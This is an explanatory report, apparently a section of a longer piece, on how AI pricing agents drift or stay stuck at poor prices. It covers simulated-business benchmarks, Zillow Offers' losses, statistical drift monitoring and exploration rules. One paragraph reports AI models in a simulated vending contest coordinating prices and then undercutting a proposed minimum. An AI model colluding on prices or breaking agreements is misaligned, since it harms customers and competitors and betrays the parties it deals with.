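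Delay matters most with dishonest suppliers, who make up about a quarter of all suppliers. Some send faulty goods, and the agent finds out only when customers return them. Because the shop pools all its stock of an item, the return rate doesn't show which supplier was responsible. Of 1,141 deals with dishonest suppliers, 943 involved an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. Seventeen of the 18 models made a larger share of their deals with dishonest suppliers late in the year than early on.

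### How current are the scores?

Vending-Bench 2, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, is another simulated business. An agent runs a vending-machine business for a year, and its score is its average final balance over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. That figure does not come from a human player's run.

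In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 came first in a three-model contest with an average balance of $11,182, or 18% of that estimate, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The comparison is rough because the three models ran competing machines and could email each other. They began coordinating prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed.

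The agent may have ended with a low balance because it paid suppliers too much, stocked the wrong products or chose poor prices, and the balance alone doesn't show which. Anthropic reported that Project Vend, a real office shop run by a version of Claude, lost money in its first phase, but that loss alone doesn't show the cause either.

Two of the models released since Ahmed and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, appear in E-Commerce Bench. Newer models don't necessarily price better. In Bazaar, Claude Opus 4.7 earned $1,001 at its default settings, compared with $2,769 for Opus 4.6. Scores also depend on a model's settings, as more reasoning raised GPT-5.4's profit sevenfold.

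### A seller that found the right price

A language model can find a good price by experimenting. Before their experiments on collusion, Keppo and colleagues checked whether their model could set prices without a competitor. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 set the price of one product for 300 periods without access to the demand curve. In each period it saw its prices, sales and profits for up to the last 100 periods, as well as its latest plan.

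The model started low, at $1.33 to $1.50. Under the experiment's demand formula, these prices earn 20–44% less than the best price, which is just over $1.80. It then tried much higher prices, including $5, at which it would sell almost nothing. By period 224 it had settled at $1.82, within 1% of the best price and less than 0.1% short of the best profit. The model gave up almost a full period's profit to test a distant price, which a myopic policy would not do.

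Keppo and colleagues show only one such run, so it isn't clear how often the model would succeed. The task was also easier than most sellers' problems. Demand stayed the same throughout and the formula had no random noise, so every price the model tried gave it an exact point on the curve. Profit had a single peak, so the model couldn't get stuck on a lower one. The proofs by Kaji and colleagues assume noisy results, so they don't rule out this success.

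The model received the result of each price before choosing the next, and it had 300 attempts. The pattern shop would need almost six years to make that many. Textbook economics may also have helped, since the model's later reasoning referred to setting marginal revenue equal to marginal cost, the standard rule for a seller without competitors.

### Separating the causes

Bandit tests isolate poor exploration well. The options stay the same and results arrive immediately, so an agent that stays on a worse option does so because of its own choices. Bazaar isolates the failure to revise an old belief, since costs stay fixed and half the customers keep their tastes. The logs can also show a self-confirming belief, as they did for Sonnet before its customer changed.

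Neither test measures the effect of feedback delay. E-Commerce Bench includes delays, but its agents also face lost records, dishonest suppliers and changing demand. If an agent buys faulty goods again, the cause may be that returns arrived late or that pooled stock hid where the goods came from. To measure the effect of delay, researchers would have to run the same agent in the same market and vary only how long results take to arrive.

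The scores are also of little use for detecting drift because they are mostly totals and averages. An agent could move its prices a long way over the year without this showing in its final balance. These tests also don't include customers who get used to a low price. In E-Commerce Bench, demand depends on how the current price compares with a fixed market price, so customers don't come to expect a discount even if an agent runs it all year.

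## Why does drift go unnoticed, and how can it be detected?

A firm that uses a pricing agent usually watches weekly revenue. The price can drift a long way before that figure looks wrong, partly because the figure leaves things out and partly because it varies by chance.

### What weekly revenue leaves out

Nobody sees what an untried price would have earned, so the $90 a week that the stuck seller missed by charging $8 never appeared in its accounts. Drift is just as hard to see in a growing market. If demand grows by 10% while worse prices reduce revenue by 6%, revenue still rises by about 3%, and the owner may give the agent the credit.

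Firms also tend to compare each new price with the previous one. Suppose an agent makes 26 weekly price changes and each lowers revenue by 0.2%. Together they lower revenue by 5%, but no test of a single change would find the problem. If revenue varies by 10% from week to week, detecting a 0.2% loss takes more than 19,000 weeks of data. The loss between the starting price and the latest price is 25 times larger, so detecting it takes about 1/600 as much data.

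An overall figure can hide poor results in one group. Suppose a shop takes $8,000 a week from new customers and $2,000 from existing ones. If revenue from new customers rises by 5% and revenue from existing customers falls by 15%, the total still rises by 1%. Similarly, a clinical system can be 95% accurate without finding any cases of a disease that 5% of patients have. Separate figures for each group would reveal the problem, but they also create more chances for a false alarm. A firm that tests 20 unrelated groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one.

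### How long a 5% loss takes to show

Even with the right comparison, chance variation can hide a loss for months. Suppose a shop's weekly revenue has a standard deviation of 10%, and its agent costs it 5%. The owner wants an 80% chance of detecting the loss (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. If the owner knows exactly what the shop would have earned on average without the agent, the number of weeks needed is

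(1.96 + 0.84)² × (10% / 5%)² = 7.85 × 4 ≈ 31.

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the power. Because the formula squares the ratio of noise to loss, a 2.5% loss would take four times as long to detect, or about 126 weeks.

Nobody knows the baseline exactly. If the owner estimates it from one year of past sales, the wait rises from 31 weeks to 79, and the result is valid only if the market hasn't changed since. Using a similar shop that keeps the old prices as a parallel control avoids that assumption. But the control's revenue also varies by chance, which doubles the variance of the difference, so the owner needs about 63 weeks of data from each shop. Any feedback delay adds to this wait, so if the loss falls on renewals six months later, the 63 weeks become 89.

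More stores shorten the wait. With m independent stores in each group, it falls to 63/m weeks. However, stores often have good and bad weeks together because of the weather, holidays or the local economy. If any two stores in a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the group's average is

σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m,

where σ is the standard deviation for one store. As the firm adds stores, this approaches σ²ρ instead of zero.

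| Stores in each group | Weeks needed, independent stores | Correlation 0.3, groups in separate regions | Correlation 0.3, shared by all stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 | 44 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 23 | 4.4 |
| 100 | Under 1 | 19 | Under 1 |

If the two groups are in separate regions, a bad month in one region looks like an effect of the agent, and adding stores cannot bring the wait below about 19 weeks. If each region has stores from both groups, a bad month affects both and cancels out of the comparison, so correlation makes the test faster. A firm with ten stores in each region would gain far more from mixing the groups than from opening another 90.

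These figures also apply only if the random variation in each week's results is independent of the week before. If successive weeks have a correlation of 0.3, all the figures nearly double.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, started Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy homes directly from their owners, renovate them and resell them. In 2021 the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars on prices whose results it learned only months later.

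In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington drew on a shareholders' complaint to summarise how Zillow set its offers for homes. Zillow began with the Zestimate, an algorithm's estimate of a home's current value. A pricing expert adjusted it, and other models predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. From February 2021, in some markets, Zillow used the Zestimate as its initial offer without involving a pricing expert.

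On Zillow's 2021 third-quarter earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton said the business had depended on forecasting home prices accurately three to six months ahead. It aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on the homes it sold. In the second quarter it made a return of 5.8%.

That return covered only a small part of the business. According to Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results*, managers judged the venture partly by the average return on homes sold during the quarter, which excludes unsold homes. In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). The value of its unsold homes rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September 2021. A good return on homes bought in winter therefore gave little information about the much larger number bought in summer.

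The court's 2022 order and its later one, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), give the sequence in which investors learned of the trouble.

| Date in 2021 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 13 September | The chief operating officer tells investors that some of the improvement in returns is "durable" |
| 18 October | Zillow pauses buying and blames a backlog of renovations |
| 31 October | Analysts at KeyBanc report that Zillow has listed many homes for less than it paid |
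| 1 November | Bloomberg reports a plan to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion |
| 2 November | Zillow announces that it will close the business |

On 2 November, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It also announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy before it found the error.

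Those sums were also forecasts, and they were too pessimistic. In February, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the homes faster and on better terms than projected. It also reported in its results that fourth-quarter losses on its stock of homes were lower than expected.

### The model, the managers or the market?

Barton blamed forecasting. Returns had swung from 5.8% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5–7% in the fourth, and he said Zillow's forecasts had missed in both directions by more than the company had modelled as possible. He mentioned the pandemic, but added that it would be naive to assume such shocks wouldn't happen again. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, blamed the market more. "COVID broke our models," she said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*.

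The shareholders blamed the managers. According to their complaint, Zillow's models at first underestimated how fast prices were rising, so its offers were too low and it missed its buying targets. Managers then started "Project Ketchup", which raised offers above the prices that the algorithm and the analysts had recommended. The shareholders allege that these increases averaged 4–8% between about June and August 2021, and that purchases more than doubled in a quarter. Zillow also allegedly cut contractors' pay. Many then refused its work, and the unsold homes piled up.

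If the allegation is true, the increases could explain between about a third and three-quarters of the swing in returns, with the forecasts, the market and the backlog still accounting for a substantial part. The court has not ruled on the allegation. Bishop (2026), in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit over failed home-flipping*, reported that the settlement still needs the court's approval. If the court approves it, the allegation will not go to trial.

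A Darden business school teaching case, *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, suggests another cause, adverse selection. Owners know things about their homes that aren't in a model's data, and they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose half of a firm's valuations are 7% too high and half are 7% too low. If 15% of owners accept the high offers and 5% accept the low ones, three-quarters of the homes the firm buys are overpriced, and it overpays by 3.5% on average. Its valuations would still be right on average across all homes.

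These numbers are realistic for Zillow. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives the Zestimate a median error of 7.26% for homes not on the market, and Barton said only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer had sold to Zillow. But adverse selection was also present in good quarters, so it cannot explain the whole swing unless it suddenly got worse.

No one can tell from the public record how much of the loss each cause produced. A firm can avoid that uncertainty by recording both the model's price and the final offer for each home, then measuring the error in both after the home sells.

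### A benchmark recorded before launch

The simplest way to detect drift is to write down a benchmark before the agent starts and never update it. For a shop, the benchmark could include the starting price, revenue per visitor, the mix of customers and the results the shop expects from the agent, with a limit for each. Every week, someone compares the current figures with the recorded ones.

A price doesn't vary by chance, so the shop can detect drift in it immediately. If the pattern shop sets a limit of 10% and its agent raises the price by 2% a week, the price crosses the limit after five changes, months before the first customer to pay the agent's prices is due to renew.

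The limits should apply to gains as well as losses. Zillow's second-quarter return was almost three times its two-point limit, on the profitable side. This was a sign that its forecasts were poor, even though the errors were still making money. A firm that investigates only losses would have ignored it.

Comparing an agent's price with a fixed benchmark reveals drift, but doesn't show whether the move was harmful or good, as the pattern shop's rise towards $50 was. It also doesn't reveal when an agent is stuck at its starting price, whether at a local optimum or because of a self-confirming belief.

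The firm also needs to decide in advance what to do when a figure crosses its limit. In the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Restoring the agent to its earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, mostly because the fault lay in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again. Similarly, if a firm resets a price but leaves the agent's estimate of demand unchanged, the price is likely to drift back.

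### A permanent holdout

Keeping a holdout group on the old policy lets a firm separate the agent's effect from changes in the market, which a fixed benchmark can't do. The firm randomly assigns stores or customers to the holdout before launch and compares them with the rest for as long as the agent runs.

Keeping a tenth of stores on the old prices costs about 0.5% of revenue if the agent's prices earn 5% more. A small holdout also makes the comparison less precise. With 100 independent stores, detecting a loss takes almost three times as long with 10 stores on the old prices as with 50.

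Spillovers between the agent's stores and the holdout stores can distort the comparison more than noise does. Suppose every store would take $10,000 a week under the old policy, and the agent cuts prices in half of them. Each discounted store draws $600 a week from a neighbouring holdout store but loses $200 on customers who would have come anyway. The discounted store then takes $10,400 and the holdout store $9,400, so the price cut appears to gain $1,000 a week per discounted store when it actually loses $200.

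| | Old policy everywhere | Agent in half the stores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's store | $10,000 | $10,400 |
| Holdout store | $10,000 | $9,400 |
| Both together | $20,000 | $19,800 |

The comparison shows an 11% advantage for the agent, while the firm as a whole has lost 1%. Spillovers can also hide a loss. In Anderson and Simester's catalogue experiment, merely seeing deep discounts made some customers buy less later. If customers in the holdout also see the agent's discounts online, they may buy less too, and the two groups will look the same.

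To limit spillovers, a firm can assign whole cities instead of individual stores, choosing cities far enough apart that few customers shop in more than one. The groups then have fewer good and bad weeks in common, so detection takes longer. With only a few cities, the wait may be closer to the 19 or 23 weeks in the table than to the figures for mixed groups.

A holdout group kept on the old prices reveals drift once the agent's prices do worse. It also reveals a local optimum or a self-confirming belief if the old price was better than the one the agent has settled on. If the agent took over a poor price and never changed it, both groups earn the same and the comparison shows no loss. The shareholders' complaint describes Zillow's Project Ketchup as raising offers across all markets, which would have left no market for comparison.

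### The CUSUM chart

A comparison of averages gives the same weight to weeks before a problem began as to weeks after. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects a change faster. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories have long used it to monitor production.

Each week, the chart adds the shortfall from the baseline, minus a small allowance k:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + shortfallₜ − k).

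The owner investigates when S rises above a threshold h. A common choice for k is half the loss worth detecting, so 2.5 points for a 5% loss. In a normal week S tends to fall, but it can't go below zero, so good weeks don't build up a negative total that would offset later losses.

Suppose a firm has ten independent stores, so their average revenue has a standard deviation of about 3.2%. The firm sets h at 10, and from week 4 the agent costs it 5% of its revenue.

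| Week | Revenue, % of baseline | Shortfall | Shortfall minus 2.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | −1 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 98 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 102 | −2 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 95 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 98 | 2 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 92 | 8 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 97 | 3 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 93 | 7 | 4.5 | 12.5 |

The sum crosses the threshold in week 8, the fifth week of the loss. A rule that triggers only when a single week falls three standard deviations below the baseline, or under about 90.5, would not have triggered by then.

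By a standard approximation, this chart takes about five weeks on average to detect a 5% loss and gives a false alarm about once in 14 years. For a single store with 10% noise, keeping false alarms that rare requires a threshold of 80, which increases the detection time to about 29 weeks. Lowering the threshold to 50 cuts the detection time to 17 weeks, but false alarms then occur every two or three years.

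The chart fails if its baseline follows the agent's recent results. Suppose revenue falls by 0.5% a week and the owner uses the average of the previous eight weeks as the baseline. Revenue is typically only about 2.2% below that baseline, which is less than the 2.5% allowance, so the sum does not tend to rise even though revenue falls by 23% over a year.

CUSUM catches drift once it starts to reduce revenue, and can catch price drift earlier if the owner also charts the price. It can't detect an agent that was stuck from the start, because nothing changes. The seller at $8 would earn its baseline of $160 every week, apart from random variation.

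### Tests that allow constant checking

The 31-week calculation assumes that the owner looks at the result once, at the end. If the owner instead applies the same test every week and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% for a single test to about 32% over 50 weekly checks.

Some sequential tests remain valid however often the owner checks. One works like a bet that starts with $1. Each week, the owner multiplies the pot by how much more likely that week's revenue would be with a 5% loss than with none. For the single shop with 10% noise, the multiplier is

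e^(5x − 0.125),

where x is the week's shortfall as a fraction of the baseline. A week that is 10% below the baseline multiplies the pot by 1.45, a week exactly on it by 0.88, and a week 10% above it by 0.54.

If there is no loss, the multiplier averages one, so the bet is fair. The chance that a fair bet ever turns $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. The owner can therefore check every day for years and raise the alarm if the pot reaches $20, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. If the agent does cost the shop 5%, the pot takes about 26 weeks on average to reach $20, though in about one case in ten it takes more than a year.

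The logarithm of the pot adds up the same weekly amounts as the CUSUM chart, multiplied by a constant, but it can fall below zero. After a year without a loss, the pot typically holds a small fraction of a cent, so if the agent then started to lose 5%, the test would need about 78 weeks to detect it. CUSUM avoids this wait because its sum can't fall below zero, but it will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

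A sequential test is therefore better for comparing a new agent with a holdout from launch onwards, and CUSUM is better for detecting later drift. The sequential test can catch an agent that settled in its first week on a worse price than the old one. A CUSUM chart with a baseline from the agent's own first months would miss this, because the baseline would already include the poor price.

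## How can an agent keep exploring without losing too much?

Monitoring alone won't help an agent that has been stuck on a poor price from the start. The agent has to deliberately try other prices, even though some will earn less. The loss can be surprisingly small, but the test can take a long time.

### Testing the price of $8

The seller stuck at $8 believes it would sell 22.5 units at $7 and 17.5 at $9, a gap of 5. In truth it would sell 30 and 10, a gap of 20. Suppose sales vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 units per period, and the seller spends eight periods at each price. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

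√(10²/8 + 10²/8) = 5.

The true gap is 15 units larger than the seller expects, which is three standard errors. If the seller gives up its belief whenever the measured gap is more than two standard errors from 5, it will discover its error about 84% of the time.

Revenue per period is $210 at a price of $7 and $90 at $9, an average of $150, compared with $160 at $8. The test therefore costs the seller $10 a period, or $160 over 16 periods. Moving to $5 afterwards gains $90 a period, which recovers that cost within two periods. The agent would not run this test unprompted, because it believes the test would cost $40 and bring no benefit.

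The main difficulty is time. If each period is a month, the test takes 16 months. Any feedback delay adds to that only once, because the seller can run the test periods back to back without waiting for each result.

Using test prices further from $8 shortens the experiment without increasing the total loss. The loss per period grows with the square of the distance from $8, but the number of periods needed shrinks by the same factor.

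| Test prices | Periods needed | Cost of the test | Gain missed while testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.50 and $8.50 | 64 | $160 | $5,760 |
| $7 and $9 | 16 | $160 | $1,440 |
| $6 and $10 | 4 | $160 | $360 |

The last column counts the extra $90 that the seller could have earned in each of those periods by charging $5. Testing a small price change is expensive mainly because the seller stays at a bad price for longer. However, the costs cancel exactly only if the demand curve is a straight line, and customers who see $6 for a while may come to expect it.

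The order of the test prices matters too. If demand grows by one unit a period and the seller charges $7 for the first eight periods and $9 for the last eight, the seller will measure a gap in demand of about 12 units instead of 20. Alternating between the two prices reduces this error to one unit. If the slope of demand also changes, a long test measures a mixture of old and new demand. *Chasing Demand* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2015) derives a limit on how close any pricing policy can come to the revenue of a seller who knows such changes in advance, and this limit depends on the total amount of change.

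### Rules that keep the price moving

After the 16 periods, the seller's estimate of the slope has a standard error of 2.5, a quarter of the true value. If the estimate is off by that much, a seller who charges the price that looks best loses less than 0.5% of revenue. To remove the remaining error, the seller has to keep varying the price, and several pricing rules build this in.

*Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) proposes a rule for setting prices. The seller charges the myopic price, the one that looks best on current estimates, unless it is too close to the average of all past prices. In that case the seller charges the best price outside a "taboo interval" around the average. The interval shrinks as data accumulate. At the rate that best balances learning and earning, an interval that extends $1 either side of the average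 in week 16 extends about 50 cents in week 256 and 25 cents in week 4,096.

A rough calculation explains this rate. Let J be the sum of the squared distances between past prices and their average. Both the cost of varying the price and the information gained are roughly proportional to J, and the remaining error in the price costs about 1/J per period. If J grows like t^α, the two costs over T periods add up to something like

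T^α + T^(1−α),

which grows most slowly when α is one half. Den Boer and Zwart's bound has the same form, with an extra logarithm in the second term. Their general proof needs α to be slightly above one half, so regret grows only slightly faster than √T. Over a period four times as long, the total loss roughly doubles and the average loss per period halves.

Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, give two conditions that are enough for good performance when demand is a straight line:

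- The squared distances of prices from their average add up to at least a fixed multiple of √t.
- The squared distances of prices from the myopic price add up to no more than another fixed multiple of √t.

A rule that meets both conditions has regret of at most order √T log T, and no rule can do better than order √T. The seller can meet them by keeping each price a shrinking distance away from the past average, much as den Boer and Zwart do, or by scheduling tests at two fixed prices. With the second method, it might charge each test price 10 times in the first 100 periods and 100 times in the first 10,000, so that tests fall from 20% of periods to 2%. A seller that kept testing in 20% of periods would learn the demand curve well but would keep losing revenue on the tests, so its regret would grow in proportion to time, as it does for a seller that never tests and gets stuck.

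These rates don't account for the seller at $8 already knowing its sales at that price almost exactly, after charging it for so long. Only the slope is uncertain. Any other price, including the best one, then provides information about the slope, so the seller can keep learning while it earns the most. Keskin and Zeevi proved that regret in this situation needs to grow only with the logarithm of T. Ignoring constants, that is about 14 after a million periods, compared with 1,000 for √T. But the stuck seller's myopic price is $8, the one price that provides no new information, so the seller still needs a rule that moves it to other prices. In a simulation of a million periods, a myopic seller's regret grew steadily, while a seller with such a rule did far better.

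Even rare tests can be enough to keep an agent from settling on a poor choice. Khezeli and Bitar (2017), in *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response*, simulated a firm that pays households to use less electricity and sells the savings on the wholesale market, without knowing how much households will save at each price. In 100 simulated histories of 2,500 days, the myopic price, which is the one that looks best on current estimates, quickly settled at a value that was, on average, well away from the best one. Regret, the total profit lost compared with using the best price, grew in proportion to time.

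A second version of the firm occasionally offered eight cents more than its average past price. It did this at random, with probability 0.2/√t on day t, or about 19 times in almost seven years. Its price moved towards the best one, and Khezeli and Bitar proved that its regret grows no faster than order √T log T. Each test was a large change, since the best price under their settings is only about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour.

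These results all come from stable markets where the seller knows the general form of demand and sees each result before setting the next price. With slow feedback, the same schedule of tests would still produce the necessary variation, but the seller would act on the results later.

### When the better choice is far away

Small price changes don't help the pattern shop at its local optimum of $20, because the better price, $60, is far away. Testing $30, $40, $50 and $60 for one week each would cost the shop $2,000 overall in first payments, and five weeks at $60 would recover that. The shop would still have to wait six months to find out whether the customers who paid $60 renew.

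Four trials cover the shop's range of prices fairly well. An agent that designs software has far more options, and recent experiments show that such agents often stay near their first idea. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming-contest problem. The runs' best scores levelled off at values between 68.3 and 100.0, and much more computing did not close the gaps.

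The agents seem to have spent most of their time refining an early approach. The researchers had a language model compare the solutions, then used its judgements to map similar solutions close together. Each run's solutions mostly stayed in one area of the map. The map is weaker evidence than the scores, because a model also wrote the descriptions used in the comparisons. On a scheduling task, the areas overlapped so much that the researchers drew no conclusions from them.

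Their remedy is to restart the agent several times from the same work:

1. Four agents start from nothing, each with about 6% of the computing budget. The one with the highest score continues alone.
2. When the run has used 33% of the budget, the system makes four copies of the leading agent's files. Each copy goes to an agent with a blank conversation history.
3. Each of these agents works with another 6% of the budget, and the one with the highest score continues alone.
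4. The system repeats the second and third steps at 66% of the budget.

Cai and colleagues tested this on 13 tasks, including packing shapes into a rectangle, breaking codes, tracing groundwater pollution and designing a small image classifier. They rescaled each task's scores to run from 0 to 1 and gave every method the same total budget.

| Method | Average, all 13 tasks | Average, 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
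| One long run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four shorter runs | 0.54 | not compared |
| Blank history, no branches | not compared | 0.55 |
| Branches that keep the history | not compared | 0.57 |
| Branches with a blank history | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Branching and clearing the history each helped, and combining them helped most, with the highest average score on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was code-breaking, where one long run solved about 155 of 200 problems and the restarted agents solved about 145, so interrupting a productive run can reduce how much gets solved.

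Telling agents to be original made no measurable difference to how often they won. In each later round, two of the four agents were told to choose a different approach from the current one. These agents won 46% of those rounds, close to the 50% expected by chance.

### Does it help to switch strategy after a stall?

A rule that restarts the agent only when progress stops may never trigger, though it seems less wasteful than a fixed schedule. When Cai and colleagues tried this in early runs, 15 of 25 runs never restarted because tiny improvements kept resetting the timer, even though the agent was making no important progress. A stall detector could fail in the same way for a pricing agent. The shop that cut its price from $5 to $3.33, for example, saw revenue rise after every cut.

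A stall rule worked better in another study. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, each with the same language model, the same code editor and 100 attempts per run. The simplest agent kept a change only if it improved the score. Its average improvement was 0.192 on the study's scale, almost the same as the 0.193 achieved by the best agent, which explored a tree of alternatives.

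The two agents did well on different tasks. The simple agent ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped, but sixth of the seven agents eventually tested on tasks where they seldom did. The seven included the researchers' own agent, which started like the simple agent and, after a set number of attempts without improvement, began to explore several branches from its best earlier versions. It averaged 0.208.

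That gain is small compared with the variation between repeat runs, and Zou and colleagues grouped the tasks only after the main experiment. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an agent has more reason to look elsewhere when it has stopped improving than when it is improving quickly. Trying many different kinds of solution was not associated with better results, but agents that moved further from the starting code did slightly better. A few trials far from the starting code may therefore be more useful than many varied ones close to it.

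The rule that decides which changes to keep can hold an agent back. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent through about 100 experiments on the design of an image-recognition network. After each experiment, the agent kept the change if accuracy improved and otherwise undid it, so it could never accept a temporary drop in accuracy to reach a better design.

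Nine of the agent's first 13 experiments succeeded, but only six of the next 29 did, with an average gain of 0.17 percentage points. The agent left this plateau after people gave it access to research papers and let it change the code more freely. The share of experiments that changed the code, rather than just the settings, rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy on the first dataset eventually rose from 95.1% to 96.6%.

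This was a single run in which people changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered. It suggests that an agent may recognise a plateau and still not leave it. Late in the project, the agent called in its notes for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on the same design. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend keeping several designs in parallel and regularly requiring a bold experiment, but they haven't tested either idea.

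An outside program can also force an agent to keep searching. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026), the agents tended to stop at the first result they could defend, and a separate monitor reopened the search after they had finished. In one run, reopening the search produced more combinations but the same final answer, so extra search doesn't guarantee an improvement. A paragraph in the prompt that encouraged ideas from other fields changed where the agent started but not where it ended up.

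### Why four branches cost more in a market

The restart method spends more than half of its budget on branches that the system discards. This is acceptable for research software. Each shape-packing run cost about $250 in model use, including about $135 for discarded branches. The failed programs harmed nobody, and the system could restore an earlier version exactly.

In a live market, each branch needs customers. If the pattern shop divided its 160 weekly visitors between four prices, each price would get 40 and take four times as long to measure as precisely. Customers in the losing branches would pay a worse price or leave, and the shop couldn't undo that by restoring an old file. Some customers would also compare prices with each other.

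Choosing the winner is also harder in a market. The graders in Cai and colleagues' tasks were deterministic, so the option with the top score was the best one, but market results vary by chance. If four prices are equally good, the one with the best results will on average look about one standard error better than it is.

A firm could still use part of the method by giving its sales record to several agents with blank histories, having each propose a price, and testing only one or two of the proposals on customers. This would take only a little computing. However, if the record contains only sales at $8, the firm can't use it to rank the proposals in advance. A blank history also wouldn't help much if the files still contained a note like the one in which Claude Sonnet called its offer "permanently locked-in".

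### A floor under total earnings

Firms can also limit how much an agent may lose while it explores. One way is to use a conservative bandit, a learning algorithm whose total earnings must always be at least a set share of what the old policy would have earned by then.

Suppose the stuck seller must keep 95% of the old policy's earnings. Each period at $8 earns $160, which is $8 more than the rule requires, so the seller builds up an allowance for experiments. Before it tries an unknown price, it must assume that the price could bring in nothing. It can therefore run its first test in period 20, because

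19 × $160 = 95% × 20 × $160.

If the seller then alternates between $7 and $9, the high revenue at $7 covers most of the shortfall at $9. Ignoring chance variation, the seller completes its 16 test periods by period 39. If it can safely assume that a test never costs more than half a period's revenue, it finishes by period 29.

The floor delays this test but doesn't prevent it, since the allowance grows for as long as the seller stays at $8. Slow feedback can make the delay much longer. If results arrive 12 periods late, the seller has to allow for the possibility that every unfinished test will earn nothing. To run 12 tests in a row, it would first need 228 periods at $8, or more than four years if the periods are weeks. A firm with late results therefore needs either a realistic limit on how much a test can lose or a separate budget for experiments.

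A floor of 95% also allows a permanent loss of up to 5%. An agent that settled on a price 4% worse than the old one would never break the rule, so the firm would still need a holdout to detect the loss.

### Changing policy only when the data support it

Safe policy improvement is stricter. The firm uses past data to estimate how a new policy would perform, and adopts it only if it is confident, for example at the 95% level, that the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

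This protects the firm from changes based on weak evidence, but it would also keep the stuck seller at $8, the price its wrong belief already led it to. The seller's records contain no sales at any other price, so no other price can pass the test.

The 16-period test would provide the missing evidence. On average, the seller would measure sales of 30 units at $7, with a lower 95% confidence limit of about 24. Even 24 units would bring in $168, more than the $160 the seller earns at $8, so it could safely move to $7. If it also assumes that demand is a straight line, it can estimate sales of 50 units at $5, with a lower limit of about 37. Even 37 units would bring in $185, so the seller could move directly to $5, the best price. The method works well once the seller has run an experiment, but the seller has to arrange that experiment separately.

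### How wide should a price corridor be?

A price corridor keeps the agent's price within a fixed range around a benchmark. It prevents the drift that a cap on each change allows. With a corridor of 10% around its starting price of $20, the pattern shop could never have charged more than $22, however many small steps its agent took.

The same limit restricts what an agent can learn. For each corridor, the table shows how many periods the stuck seller would need for its test if it used the outermost prices, and the most it could then earn without leaving the corridor.

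| Corridor around $8 | Test prices | Periods needed | Highest revenue allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $7.84 and $8.16 | 625 | $169 |
| 5% | $7.60 and $8.40 | 100 | $182 |
| 10% | $7.20 and $8.80 | 25 | $202 |
| 25% | $6 and $10 | 4 | $240 |

With weekly periods and a 2% corridor, the test would take 12 years, which is too long to be practical, and the seller could gain only $9 a week from the result. The seller would need a 37.5% corridor to reach $5.

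A narrow corridor can also conflict with a rule that requires variation. If the taboo interval excludes prices within $1 of an $8 average, and the corridor allows only prices within 80 cents of it, the seller has no permitted price. Den Boer and Zwart avoid this by making the interval small enough to leave room within the price limits. Their guarantee also assumes that the best price is inside those limits, but a firm that has drawn its corridor around a wrong price cannot know whether it is.

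If an agent's price stays at the edge of its corridor, the owner has a reason to check the benchmark, but the benchmark may still be right. Den Boer and Zwart proved that a myopic seller can get stuck at its highest permitted price even when the best price is lower.

One solution is to set separate limits for everyday prices and for tests. The agent keeps prices within a narrow range most of the time, and the firm schedules short tests outside that range, with the prices and end date fixed in advance. The tests also need to be exempt from any cap on weekly price changes. A cap of 0.8% a week limits drift over 12 weeks to about 10%, but the agent would then take 32 weeks to get from $7 to $9.

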